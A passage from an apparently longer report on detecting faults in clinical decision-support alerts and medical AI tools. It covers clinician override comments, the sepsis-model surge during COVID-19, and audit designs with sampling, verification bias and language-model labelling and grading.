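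In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) analysed 68 cases from 14 US sites. They interviewed staff at five organisations, asked for further cases through professional mailing lists, and looked for unknown faults by examining alert counts from four organisations and override comments from one.

| How the fault came to light | Cases |
|---|---|
| A user reported it | 37 |
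| Someone reviewed counts of how often the alert fired | 17 |
| Someone reviewed override comments | 5 |
| Testing | 5 |
| Other | 4 |

Users contacted the help desk, filed safety reports or went directly to the people who maintained the alerts. Most of them had no special role in the hospital's IT. Override comments also count as observer reports, so clinicians' observations account for 42 of the 68 discoveries, or 62%.

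These figures don't show that users detect faults better than logs do. Most cases came from interviews, so somebody already knew about those faults. Fewer organisations reported testing or monitoring alerts after launch than testing them beforehand, and without this later checking a hospital depends on its users to notice faults. Wright and colleagues call the reliance on users "concerning" and believe that good testing and monitoring would prevent most malfunctions or detect them far sooner.

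Other details of the collection better support the case for clinicians' reports. In 37 of the 68 cases, the alert had been faulty since its first day. A chart used to detect changes is unlikely to reveal such a fault, because there is no earlier period of correct behaviour to compare against. In 14 cases, the alert fired for the right patients but displayed the wrong text or suggested the wrong action. One alert about sickle cell disease asked users to confirm that the patient did not have gestational diabetes. Anyone who read that message could see the mistake, even though the number of alerts would look normal.

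Users were much worse at noticing when alerts failed to appear, which happened in 18 cases. One hospital used an outside service to judge whether imaging orders were appropriate, and a connection fault blocked the service's advice for four days. Alerts fell from more than 1,000 a day to zero, but nobody complained, and automated monitoring found the fault.

### What angry comments revealed

Five of the 68 faults were found because a student noticed how annoyed some override comments sounded. Doctors had typed these comments into the alert, often as if somebody would read them, but the hospital kept them only for audit. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) then tested whether such comments could identify faulty rules systematically.

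Researchers collected alerts from Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital group, from May 2015 to March 2017. Of 282 rules that had fired at least once, 120 had ten or more comments, 36,369 in total. For each of these 120 rules, a reviewer read up to 50 randomly chosen comments and checked them against the patient's chart and the rule's logic. She classed a rule as broken if at least one alert had fired contrary to the rule's stated logic, and as improvable if the logic worked as written but ignored something important in the chart. A second reviewer checked her conclusions.

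The team judged 62 rules broken and 13 improvable, and found no fault in the other 45. The 75 faulty rules made up 27% of all the rules in use, and the true share may be higher, because the team didn't examine the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments. But the team counted a rule as broken if it misfired even once, so the count doesn't mean that half of the alerts were wrong.

The comments often pointed to the cause. An alert about digoxin and low potassium drew the complaint "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3". The alert fired whenever the potassium field contained text, such as "hemolyzed" for a spoiled blood sample. After the repair, the number of alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. Doctors responded to another alert with "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". It recommended beta blockers for patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug database put carvedilol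 in a separate class.

Hospitals with less time might want to investigate the most suspicious rules first, so Aaron and colleagues compared three ways of ranking the 120 rules:

- **Comment frequency** is the number of comments on a rule divided by the number of times it fired.
- **The cranky-word list** contains words, phrases and punctuation that suggest frustration. A rule's score is the share of its comments that match the list.
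- **The Naïve Bayes classifier** learned from ten comments per rule that the reviewer had marked as worth investigating or not. A rule's score is the share of its comments that the classifier considers worth investigating.

The classifier works out how often each word, or pair of neighbouring words, occurs in the two groups of marked comments. For a new comment, it then calculates

P(worth investigating | words) ∝ P(worth investigating) × P(word 1 | worth investigating) × P(word 2 | worth investigating) × …

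It does the same for "not worth investigating" and chooses the group with the higher value. The method is called naïve because it treats the words as independent of each other.

| Ranking | Faulty rules in the top 10 | In the top 20 | In the top 30 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment frequency | 5 | 8 | 14 | 0.487 |
| Cranky-word list | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0.723 |
| Naïve Bayes classifier | 9 | 17 | 26 | 0.738 |
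| Random order (expected) | about 6 | about 12 | about 19 | 0.5 |

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. Counting comments ranked faulty rules no better than chance, perhaps because doctors also comment on correct alerts to explain their decisions. The wording of the comments was much more informative. The classifier did only slightly better than the word list, although it took far more work to build.

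The comparison is somewhat circular, because the reviewer had found the faults by reading users' comments. A broken rule would have counted as sound if no user's comment revealed the problem. The rankings therefore predict which rules someone reading the comments would judge faulty, and these may differ from the rules that are actually faulty.

Staff at Partners HealthCare could read every comment, so they used neither ranking to limit what they read. The comments averaged 25 characters, and those in the study amounted to about 55 a day. The team that maintains the alerts now gets a daily email of the previous day's comments, with the cranky ones highlighted. It also monitors how often each rule fires, because comments can't reveal that an alert has stopped firing.

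### Why one alert surged at the Mayo Clinic

In later work at the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) began with logs and then asked clinicians to explain them. For *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, they screened about 1,500 alerts that interrupt the user's work, using data from January to June 2023. Eleven of the alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. Counts were stable for eight of the eleven and rose sharply for the other three.

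One of the three alerts warned staff that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the infection. It surged in April 2023, mostly at one site, and came to account for almost 10% of overrides. A panel of more than thirty experts had quickly suggested reasons for the most overridden stable alerts but was unfamiliar with this one. A technical group found no errors in its logic and no recent changes to it.

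Staff closer to the work supplied the explanation. The Mayo Clinic had just ended universal masking for COVID-19 and now required masks only around high-risk patients. The alert began as a surveillance tool for infection-control administrators, but a later change made it interrupt bedside nurses as well. Many nurses at the site were new and considered infection surveillance outside their job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing the alert only to the administrators, without interrupting them.

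The counts were enough to find this alert but could not have led to that remedy. Someone with only the log might have looked for a software fault, as the technical group did, or blamed the nurses for ignoring a valid warning.

### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of the pandemic

Evidence from rule-based alerts applies only partly to machine learning. A single comment can expose a broken rule because a reviewer can compare the alert with the written logic, but a learned model has no written logic to check. If the model estimates a patient's risk at 27% and the patient stays well, the estimate may still be right, since 73 out of 100 such patients should stay well. Clinicians' reports about a learned model are therefore most convincing when many arrive together.

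In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported that the Epic Sepsis Model was raising too many alerts. The model, made by the electronic-record company Epic Systems, warns staff about patients who may be developing sepsis. The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the committee that switched the model off, discuss the the case in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They attribute the spurious alerts to a change in the patients, because they believe the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

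In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later reconstructed what the logs contained. They counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan, and lined up the weeks relative to the first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Alerts as a share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
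| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

A chart of the number of alerts would have looked normal in the first week, because the hospitals had fewer patients as the alert rate rose. A chart of the share of patients with alerts would have started to rise that week and been well above normal by the second. If Michigan's figures followed the same course, a hospital that charted the share could have known about the surge before it paused the model.

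The chart would not have shown whether the extra alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the patients who remained were sicker. Even if none of the patients missing from the wards would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alerts only from 9% to about 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from additional alerts. These could have been false alarms or correct warnings about very ill people. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so their study confirms the nurses' complaint about the number of alerts but not the committee's explanation.

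The nurses' reports were still good grounds for a pause. As Wong and colleagues point out, even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time, and many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection. The hospital needed to know whether the alerts were helping nurses care for patients in those weeks, and the nurses could judge that.

Alert volume remains a problem for this model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the model's second version on 227,091 inpatient stays in four US health systems. It ranked patients fairly well, but its positive predictive value was low, the alert burden was high and performance varied widely between institutions. Too many alerts can also weaken the reporting that exposed the problem in 2020, because clinicians who stop reading alerts won't comment on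 them.

### The mammography upgrade

In a simpler case, the AI recall rate at a breast-screening site tripled after a software upgrade. According to the Royal College, the clinical team noticed the increase, which threatened to overwhelm the service. An analysis then traced the change to the contrast and processing of the new images. After recalibration, the recall rate returned to what clinicians expected, and the AI still had high sensitivity for cancers.

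A log would have shown the jump immediately. If the rate tripled to nearly 50%, it was about one in six before. A site that screens 60 women a day would have gone from about 10 AI recalls a day to about 30 after the upgrade. The upper limit of a daily control chart would be about 19, so the chart would almost certainly have raised an alarm on the first day. If the log also recorded the mammography machines' software version, staff could have linked the jump to the upgrade within minutes.

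Clinicians had no advantage in speed here, but they knew that a screening service can't recall half of the women it sees, and they could open the flagged images and judge whether anything was there. They would have found a smaller change harder to notice. If the rate had risen from 10 recalls a day to 13, each reader would have seen only a few more flags than usual.

Both the sepsis surge and the mammography upgrade produced many false or unwanted flags, the kind of fault that users of rule-based alerts also noticed most readily. Neither case is evidence that clinicians would notice if a model began to miss disease.

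### A national channel and a larger role for physicians

A clinician who sees an AI error once can't tell whether it is isolated or has happened many times across the country. On 25 August 2026, ECRI (2026), a US patient-safety non-profit, announced that it was extending its Problem Reporting Network to cover AI. The network has taken reports about medical devices since 1972. It now has a specific pathway for suspected AI errors, incorrect outputs and unsafe behaviour, including errors caught before they reached a patient.

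Reporting to ECRI is free and confidential. Its clinical and engineering experts triage and investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators, with recommendations for reducing the risk. ECRI still wants hospitals to use the state and federal channels that the law requires.

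ECRI justifies the extension by noting that no central body in healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong answers. Voluntary reports alone can't show this, because nobody counts the correct answers or the unreported errors. The network is better suited to finding faults that recur. At the Mayo Clinic, each failure of the artery-outlining tool on the new scanners looked unique until the team pooled its data. A national collection could similarly reveal patterns in faults that occur once or twice per hospital.

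Other proposals would give physicians a defined role in surveillance. Finlayson and colleagues provide a checklist of ways a model's data can change, and for nearly every item they assign one task to the hospital's AI committee and another to frontline clinicians. The committee monitors accuracy and calibration, while clinicians flag a model that starts to overestimate risk in a particular season or whose predictions make less sense for outpatients than for inpatients. Clinicians should also report new documentation templates that the IT department may have missed, and patients who differ from those their service normally sees.

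Clinicians can observe much of what the checklist covers, but some items require knowledge that few of them have. For example, they are supposed to flag models that depend on diagnostic codes, because coding habits may have changed since training, but a ward doctor rarely knows which inputs a model uses. The committee could more easily look up the inputs and ask doctors only whether their coding has changed.

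Siontis and colleagues want feedback to be structured and built into routine work, so that doctors can report a problem without leaving the patient's record. Aaron and colleagues suggest doing this simply, with a contact link inside each alert. Finlayson and colleagues add that whoever receives a report should tell the sender that they have noted the concern and, where appropriate, acted on it. The doctors who typed "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" got no such reply because nobody was reading the comment field.

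## The case for formal audit

If the pneumothorax detector and the radiologist both miss a small pneumothorax, the log shows a normal run and nobody files a report. People who favour formal audits base their case on errors like this one. They argue that a hospital can learn whether outputs were right only by choosing a set of cases, establishing the truth in each and comparing it with the output. The choice mustn't depend on whether anyone suspected an error, or the audit will find only the errors that staff already know how to spot.

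In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) warn of errors that "might be entirely missed without proactive investigation". They expect AI and clinicians to make different kinds of errors. By their account, 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, as when a reader finds one abnormality and stops looking for a second. Software searches the whole image every time, but it may have learned a shortcut, such as recognising the surgeon's pen marks around a skin cancer instead of the cancer. Clinicians who check each other's work get little practice at spotting that kind of error.

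### From one-off validation to repeated audit

Liu and colleagues adapted their procedure from a general framework for auditing AI. Auditors define what the system is for and what harm it could do, list the ways it could fail, and rank the failures by severity and likely frequency. They collect the relevant data, the model version and any earlier evaluations, then test the system. The audit ends with a decision to keep the system, restrict it, add human checks or withdraw it, and with a plan for the next audit.

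Liu and colleagues' worked example is an audit of a hip-fracture detector. The auditors scored each possible failure from 1 to 4 for both severity and frequency. They left out a third common score, for how easily staff would detect the failure, because most of the failures would have been hard to detect in the existing workflow. The Lancet Digital Health's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022) reports that the audit found a drop in sensitivity at the threshold fixed in advance, and several conditions in which the detector failed repeatedly. The detector also missed a fracture that Liu and colleagues call extremely obvious. The audit took place before clinical use and relied on a labelled test set, which a hospital running a live system often lacks.

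Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, argue that passing external validation, a test on data from outside the institution that built the model, proves too little. They would have each hospital test the model on its own past records, run it in shadow mode to compare its outputs with the clinical truth, tune it, and then retest it at intervals. They would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients, care and record-keeping differ so much between those cities. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, likewise expect performance to vary between places and over time.

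Youssef and colleagues make their proposal in a two-page letter without new data. Tuning also has a drawback that they don't discuss. Once each hospital has its own version of a model, no hospital can rely on another's audit.

Actual monitoring is more modest than either proposal. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed people working with radiology AI and found that ten of them weren't monitoring it, largely because their projects were still at an early stage. Most answers therefore described how people had first evaluated a tool and how they might monitor it later. A fairly common method was to compare past AI results with radiologists' reports by hand.

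### The Royal College's pneumothorax protocol

The Royal College of Radiologists' example protocol for this comparison has a simple and an in-depth version. In the simple version, staff collect every film that the AI flagged over a set period, review each film and its report, and calculate the positive predictive value. They also check whether emergency doctors had noted the pneumothorax before the radiologist's report arrived. This version excludes unflagged films, so it can't measure sensitivity.

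The in-depth version starts in shadow mode and continues after launch:

1. Software searches the radiologists' reports for pneumothorax and excludes phrases such as "no pneumothorax".
2. Staff match each AI output to the report on the same film.
3. An expert radiologist reviews the discordant films, in both directions, to establish the truth.
4. Staff calculate accuracy and, for the shadow phase, the enhanced detection rate, which is the share of all confirmed pneumothoraces that the AI flagged and the original report missed.
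5. Once clinicians can see the output, staff repeat the audit and compare how often radiologists and emergency doctors detect a pneumothorax with how often they did before.

Suppose the invented hospital's 10,000 films give these results in shadow mode:

| | Report mentions pneumothorax | Report doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags the film | 304 | 96 |
| AI doesn't flag it | 12 | 9,588 |

The expert confirms a pneumothorax in 16 of the 96 films that only the AI flagged and in all 12 that only the report mentioned. If the 304 agreed cases are also real, there are 332 confirmed pneumothoraces, and the enhanced detection rate is 16 / 332, or 4.8%. The AI could have added at most this much, and only if radiologists had believed every correct flag. They would also have had to dismiss 80 false alarms.

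The College defines an AI flag as a false positive if the report doesn't confirm it. A department that applies this definition literally will count the same 16 films both as AI errors and as the AI's added value. It can avoid the contradiction by using the expert's verdict wherever there is one, which raises the positive predictive value from 76% (304 of 400) to 80%.

The College also suggests, as an example, that if disagreement between the AI and radiologists on pneumothorax cases rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits, the department could review the affected cases and watch all pneumothorax detections more closely until it understands the cause. Such a rise is stronger evidence of a real change when the audits include more cases. In two audits of 100 cases each, a rise from 3 disagreements to 8 could easily be chance, but in two audits of 400 cases each, a rise from 12 to 32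 would be very unlikely without a real change.

The department must also use the same denominator each time. The 108 disagreements in the table are 1.1% of all films, but 26% of the films that were positive according to the AI, the report or both. For detecting change, the College accepts a comparison without an expert settling the disagreements, as long as the method stays the same, but it recommends manual review for calculating sensitivity and specificity.

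Even with that review, nobody looks again at the 9,588 films on which the AI and the report agree that there is no pneumothorax. If both are wrong about one, the audit counts both as correct. The problem can get worse after launch, because radiologists may see the AI's output before they write the report used to check it.

### Checking films that nobody questioned

If the hospital knows of 12 misses and clinicians have reported no others, the AI's sensitivity appears to be 320 / 332, or 96%.

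An auditor now draws 300 of the 9,600 unflagged films at random. An expert rereads them, using later CT scans where they exist, and finds 3 pneumothoraces. Each sampled film stands for 9,600 / 300 = 32 films, so 3 misses in the sample imply about 96 in total:

sensitivity = 320 / (320 + 96) = 77%

The estimate is rough because it is based on only 3 misses. The 95% range for the miss rate is about 0.2% to 2.9%, which means 20 to 278 missed cases and a sensitivity of 54% to 94%. Even 94% is below the 96% estimated from the known misses.

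The gap between 96% and 77% is an example of verification bias, which arises when staff verify only some cases and the AI's output influences which ones. Of the 9,684 films whose reports didn't mention a pneumothorax, the expert reviewed the 96 that the AI had flagged and none of the other 9,588. The calculation therefore includes all of the detector's successes but omits most of its failures.

Weighting each checked film by the number of films it represents, as the factor of 32 did above, corrects for this. It works because the expert checked a random sample of the unflagged films. The 12 known misses can't be weighted in the same way, because nobody knows what share of all misses comes to light as those did, so they show only that there were at least 12.

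A sample with no misses can also come from a system that does miss cases. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of finding no misses in *n* films is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 / *n*. So after *n* cases with no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3 / *n*, with 95% confidence. This is known as the rule of three. If the expert had found no misses in 300 films, the miss rate could still be 1%, which would mean 96 missed cases and a sensitivity of 77%.

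The same rule gives the sample size needed to show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 90%. The hospital must rule out more than about 35 misses among the 9,600 films, which takes roughly 810 films without a single miss. A good detector would often fail this test. If there were 20 misses in total, giving a sensitivity of 94%, a sample of 810 films would have less than a one in five chance of containing none of them. A hospital would usually do better to accept some misses in the sample and report a range for sensitivity. Quadrupling the sample to 1,200 films, with 12 misses, would narrow that range to between 66% and 87%.

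Stratified sampling gets more from the same effort. The auditor divides the films into groups (strata) and samples some groups more heavily than others. Misses are likely to be concentrated among films that scored just below the detector's threshold. Suppose that 600 of the unflagged films did so, and the auditor draws 90 of these and 210 of the remaining 9,000:

| Group | Films | Sampled | Misses found | Estimated misses |
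|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 600 | 90 | 9 | 60 |
| All other unflagged films | 9,000 | 210 | 1 | 43 |
| Total | 9,600 | 300 | 10 | 103 |

The estimated sensitivity is 320 / 423, or 76%. An auditor who forgot the weights would multiply the 10 misses in 300 films by 32 and get 320 misses and a sensitivity of 50%. With the right weights, if 72 of 96 misses lay in the group just below the threshold, these 300 films would estimate the total number of misses about as precisely as a simple random sample of 630.

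The larger group still needs a fair share of the sample because it contains the films that the detector marked clear with high confidence, and each miss found there adds 43 to the estimate.

### Auditing by subgroup

An average sensitivity of 77% could mean 77% for everyone, or 90% for most patients and very low for a few. Liu and colleagues therefore want auditors to break results down by patient characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity, and by groups that matter for the particular task, which come from the earlier list of possible failures. They also want auditors to follow up patterns found by reading through the errors one by one.

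Choosing task-specific groups takes clinical knowledge. A pneumothorax detector could learn to recognise the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its overall sensitivity might then look good even if it missed many untreated cases, which are the ones where an alert could help. An auditor who knows this will report sensitivity separately for X-rays without a drain.

Small numbers limit what an audit can prove about a subgroup. Suppose that 60 of the 300 randomly sampled films show patients lying down, and that the expert finds no misses among them. By the rule of three, the miss rate for such films could still be as high as 5%, or 96 missed cases among the roughly 1,900 that were unflagged. Searching many subgroups also produces more false alarms, just as running many control charts does in a hospital.

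Liu and colleagues accept both points and treat subgroup results as leads that auditors should confirm in a large enough sample. If a hospital knows in advance which groups it is concerned about, it can make those groups strata and oversample them from the start. The Royal College suggests that departments join national or multicentre studies of demographic differences where they can, instead of running their own.

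### Auditing visit notes and other generated text

There is no single correct note to compare an AI scribe's draft with, so the most direct check is against the recording or transcript of the consultation. Without one, a reviewer may notice that a note contradicts itself but can't tell that it leaves out a symptom the patient mentioned. The hospital also has to keep the software's original draft. An audit of signed notes measures the errors that remain after clinicians' corrections, which matters for patients but makes the software look more accurate than it is.

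As with films, the auditor should choose notes at random, with extra sampling of visits where errors seem more likely or more harmful, such as those with an interpreter or a change of medication. Serious errors in notes may be common enough for a moderate sample to be useful. If 10 of 200 notes omit something important, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 9%.

Reviewers then score each note against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, which mostly Google employees wrote, lists criteria for generated text under accuracy, safety and usefulness, and proposes turning each into a statement that reviewers rate on a scale. Applied to visit notes, some of them might read as follows:

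| Criterion | What the reviewer asks about the draft |
|---|---|
| Groundedness | Does the recording support every statement? |
| Critical omissions | Does it leave out an allergy, a warning symptom or anything else whose absence could cause harm? |
| Severity of harm | How badly could the patient suffer if the clinician signed it unchanged? |
| Comprehensiveness | Does it include the rest of what the next clinician needs? |
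| Coherence and succinctness | Can that clinician find the main points quickly? |

Separate scores help because a draft can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, a note that records only the patient's sore throat may be fully grounded but omit the chest pain she mentioned on her way out.

At least two people should score some of the same notes, to find out whether the rubric means the same thing to both. The share of notes on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers each mark 10 of 100 notes as seriously wrong, but only 5 of these are the same notes. They agree on 90 notes (5 bad and 85 good), which sounds impressive. Two people who each picked 10 notes at random would agree on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

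κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers conventionally call values above 0.80 almost perfect, and 0.44 is well below that. These two reviewers should discuss the notes they scored differently and rewrite the rubric before they score any more.

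### Language models that extract labels

Reading thousands of radiology reports by hand is slow, so auditors increasingly use language models to do it. In its Assess-AI registry, the American College of Radiology uses commercial language models to extract findings from reports that hospitals submit without patients' names. It treats these findings as a "surrogate ground truth" and compares them with the clinical AI's output. According to The ICE Community (2026), the registry covers twelve uses of AI, including detecting pneumothorax and bleeding inside the skull. Hospitals can compare their figures with national benchmarks and investigate for themselves the cases where the AI and the report disagree.

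Rohren and colleagues (2025), in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, applied the idea to a commercial detector of bleeding inside the skull. ChatGPT read the reports of 332,809 head CT scans from 37 radiology practices. To validate ChatGPT's labels, reviewers examined the images and reports of 200 scans drawn at random from those the detector had flagged. According to *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection*, a trade report on the study, the labels had an accuracy of 99.5%, a positive predictive value of 100% and a negative predictive value of 98.8%. ChatGPT's only error was to miss a bleed that the radiologist had described outside the report's summary section.

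This is a strong result, but one error in 200 is compatible with a true error rate as high as 2.8%. More importantly, the detector had flagged all 200 scans, so the validation can't show how well ChatGPT labels reports on unflagged scans, which an auditor needs to find misses.

The same 200 scans also show the risk of treating reports as the truth. Radiologists working with the detector's help had a sensitivity of 93.6%. With the other published rates, this works out to 8 of 125 bleeds missing from their reports. A hospital that relied on the reports would have counted the detector's correct flags for those 8 as false alarms.

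Labels from other tasks are less accurate. Imaging Technology News' *Report Shows GPT-4 Can Detect, Classify Critical Findings in Radiology Reports* (2025) describes a test on more than 400 reports, in which GPT-4 found 87% of the critical findings present and 90% of those it identified were real. Even a small error rate distorts measured sensitivity when disease is rare. If a language model wrongly read a pneumothorax into 1% of the invented hospital's reports on unflagged films, about 96 films would be wrongly counted as misses. The detector's measured sensitivity would fall from 96% to 75%, although the detector itself had not changed.

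For this reason, radiologists usually review the cases where the label and the AI disagree. *Using a Large Language Model for Postdeployment Monitoring*, a study summary on AI vendor Aidoc's website, describes this arrangement for 11,999 CT scans checked for clots in the lungs. Such reviews remove the false misses, but they can't recover a clot that the radiologist reported if the detector and the language model both overlooked it, because the label and the AI then agree. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), which tested a group of language models on reports about bleeding in the skull, acknowledges that its focus on discordant scans biased its evaluation. The bias probably made the language models look worse, because discordant reports tend to be harder.

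*Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) shows a better way to check such labels. Radiologists labelled 100 randomly chosen chest CT reports for 18 abnormalities, which gave 1,800 answers for estimating the labels' overall accuracy. They separately reviewed 100 disagreements between the dataset's original labels and those of GPT-5.4, 50 in each direction. For abnormalities on which the two sets of labels agreed poorly, they reviewed up to 50 more in each direction. Reviewing disagreements shows which source tends to be wrong and why. Because the radiologists worked from the text of the reports, they could check whether a label matched the report but not whether the report was correct about the patient.

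Ambiguous wording is the hardest part. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) found that a language model identified only some of the findings that human readers had marked as uncertain in reports on arm X-rays. *Automated Extraction of Unstructured Post-SBRT Toxicity Data from Radiology Reports* (2026), a study of radiotherapy side effects, concludes that disagreement between humans sets an upper limit on the model's performance. If an auditor leaves out uncertain reports, the figures will be cleaner but will cover only the easy cases. Reports with phrases such as "possible small pneumothorax" should have their own category, and a person should check the images.

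### Language models as graders

A language model can also apply the rubric to generated text. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* supports this because a model can grade far more cases than experts could read, but warns that such graders tend to favour longer answers and text like their own. It recommends using a grader from a different model family than the system under test and validating the grader against examples that experts have scored.

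*MRI2Rep* shows how hard that validation is to interpret. In this 2026 study of software that writes liver MRI reports, two radiologists scored 40 AI reports and 60 original ones without knowing which were which. The first accepted 75% of the AI reports and the second 70%, while a language model used as a grader accepted 61.8%. *MRI2Rep* takes this as evidence that the grader is stricter than radiologists and suitable as an automated judge. But with only 40 AI reports, the 95% range around the first radiologist's 75% runs from about 59% to 87%, so the grader may not be stricter. Similar acceptance rates also don't prove that the grader and the radiologists reject the same reports. A hospital should compare their decisions case by case and look most closely at dangerous errors that the grader passed.

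*Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) directly compared two language models with radiologists on 328 test items. Each model agreed with each radiologist about as often as the radiologists agreed with each other, with agreement of roughly 0.70 to 0.74. That would justify using such a model as one more reviewer, but not as a reference standard, since the radiologists themselves often disagreed.

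Grading the same cases repeatedly adds less evidence than the number of grades suggests. In *Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction*, ten human readers and ten runs of ChatGPT each diagnosed the same 23 cases. Answers about the same case resembled each other, so the 460 answers provided only as much information as about 81 independent ones. An auditor with a fixed budget will usually learn more by reading more notes than by scoring the same notes again.

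### Cost, delay, rare errors and disagreement

The usual objection to audits is the effort they take. At two minutes a film, a radiologist needs ten hours to reread 300 films and a full working week to reread 1,200. *Large language models for automatable real-world performance monitoring*, a preprint on diagnostic support tools, describes clinicians' reviews as "costly, slow, and difficult to sustain". Audit designers reply that a hospital can match the effort to the risk. The Royal College would have hospitals regularly audit tools for urgent findings such as pneumothorax and check lower-risk tools more lightly. It considers a smaller manual review acceptable where a hospital can't search reports automatically. The smaller review saves time, but a hospital that chooses it can't estimate the tool's sensitivity.

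Audits are also slower than daily control charts. If a hospital audits every six months, a fault that begins at a random time will continue for three months on average before the next audit, and longer while the experts read the films. The College suggests watching indirect signs between audits, such as the share of films flagged, and watching more closely after updates to the AI or the scanners. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) proposes using changes in inputs and outputs, together with the AI's own uncertainty, to decide which cases people should review first when labels arrive late. This finds problems faster than reviewing a random sample, but the random sample is still needed because the AI may make a confident error on a film that looks ordinary.

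Some errors are too rare to show up reliably in a sample of practical size. If a detector makes a disastrous mistake on one film in 10,000, a random sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including one. Liu and colleagues therefore also have auditors anticipate the worst failures, study every known error for a pattern, and test the system with difficult or deliberately altered inputs. A hospital can do this without access to the model's code if the developer lets it submit new cases and see the results. These tests can show that a failure is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens.

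The hardest objection to answer is that expert reviewers disagree with each other. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* reports that two physicians commonly differ by 30–40% or more when they rate the same material. With that much disagreement, a fall of five percentage points in the error rate between two audits may reflect only a change of reviewer. Audit designers respond by choosing a firmer reference standard where one exists, such as CT for pneumothorax, and by training reviewers on a shared rubric. They send cases still in dispute to adjudicators who don't know which answer came from the AI. Repeating some old cases in each new audit also helps, because a change in the scores on those cases comes from the reviewers and not the software. No scan or laboratory test can settle whether generated text is correct, so audits of it should report both the error rate and how much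 the reviewers disagreed.

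## Can accuracy be measured once the system changes care?

When a system predicts an event that clinicians can prevent, its output can affect whether the event happens, so auditors can't treat the outcome as independent of the output. If a useful alert leads to treatment that prevents the event, the patient's record looks like that of a false alarm.

Suppose the invented hospital's deterioration score flags 1,000 patients and puts their average risk at 30%. The score is right, so 300 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Clinicians treat all 1,000, which halves the risk, and 150 deteriorate. On a calibration chart, the model appears to predict twice the real risk. The hospital counts 850 false alarms, but only 700 of those patients would have stayed well without the extra treatment. The treatment prevented deterioration in the other 150. No single patient's record shows which group they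 belong to.

The total number of events is just as ambiguous. There would also be 150 events if the model overestimated risk by a factor of two and the treatment did nothing. If the treatment did work but staff grew tired of the alerts and acted on only half of them, events would rise to 225 and the model would seem better calibrated, even though care had got worse.

Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that the more effective an AI system is, the faster its performance will appear to degrade. The idea is older than the current systems and appears in the title of a 2019 article by Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* Later work has tried to specify when the problem arises and what a hospital can do about it.

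### When a prediction makes itself come true

The error can also run the other way. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

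With invented figures for 1,000 patients, half with each kind of tumour, the result might be:

| Policy | Alive at six months, fast-growing | Alive at six months, slow-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 200 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 100 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 0.71 |

The AUC here measures how well the model ranks survivors above patients who died, with ties counting as half. It rises because 100 more people die in the group predicted to do badly, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would call the deployment a success.

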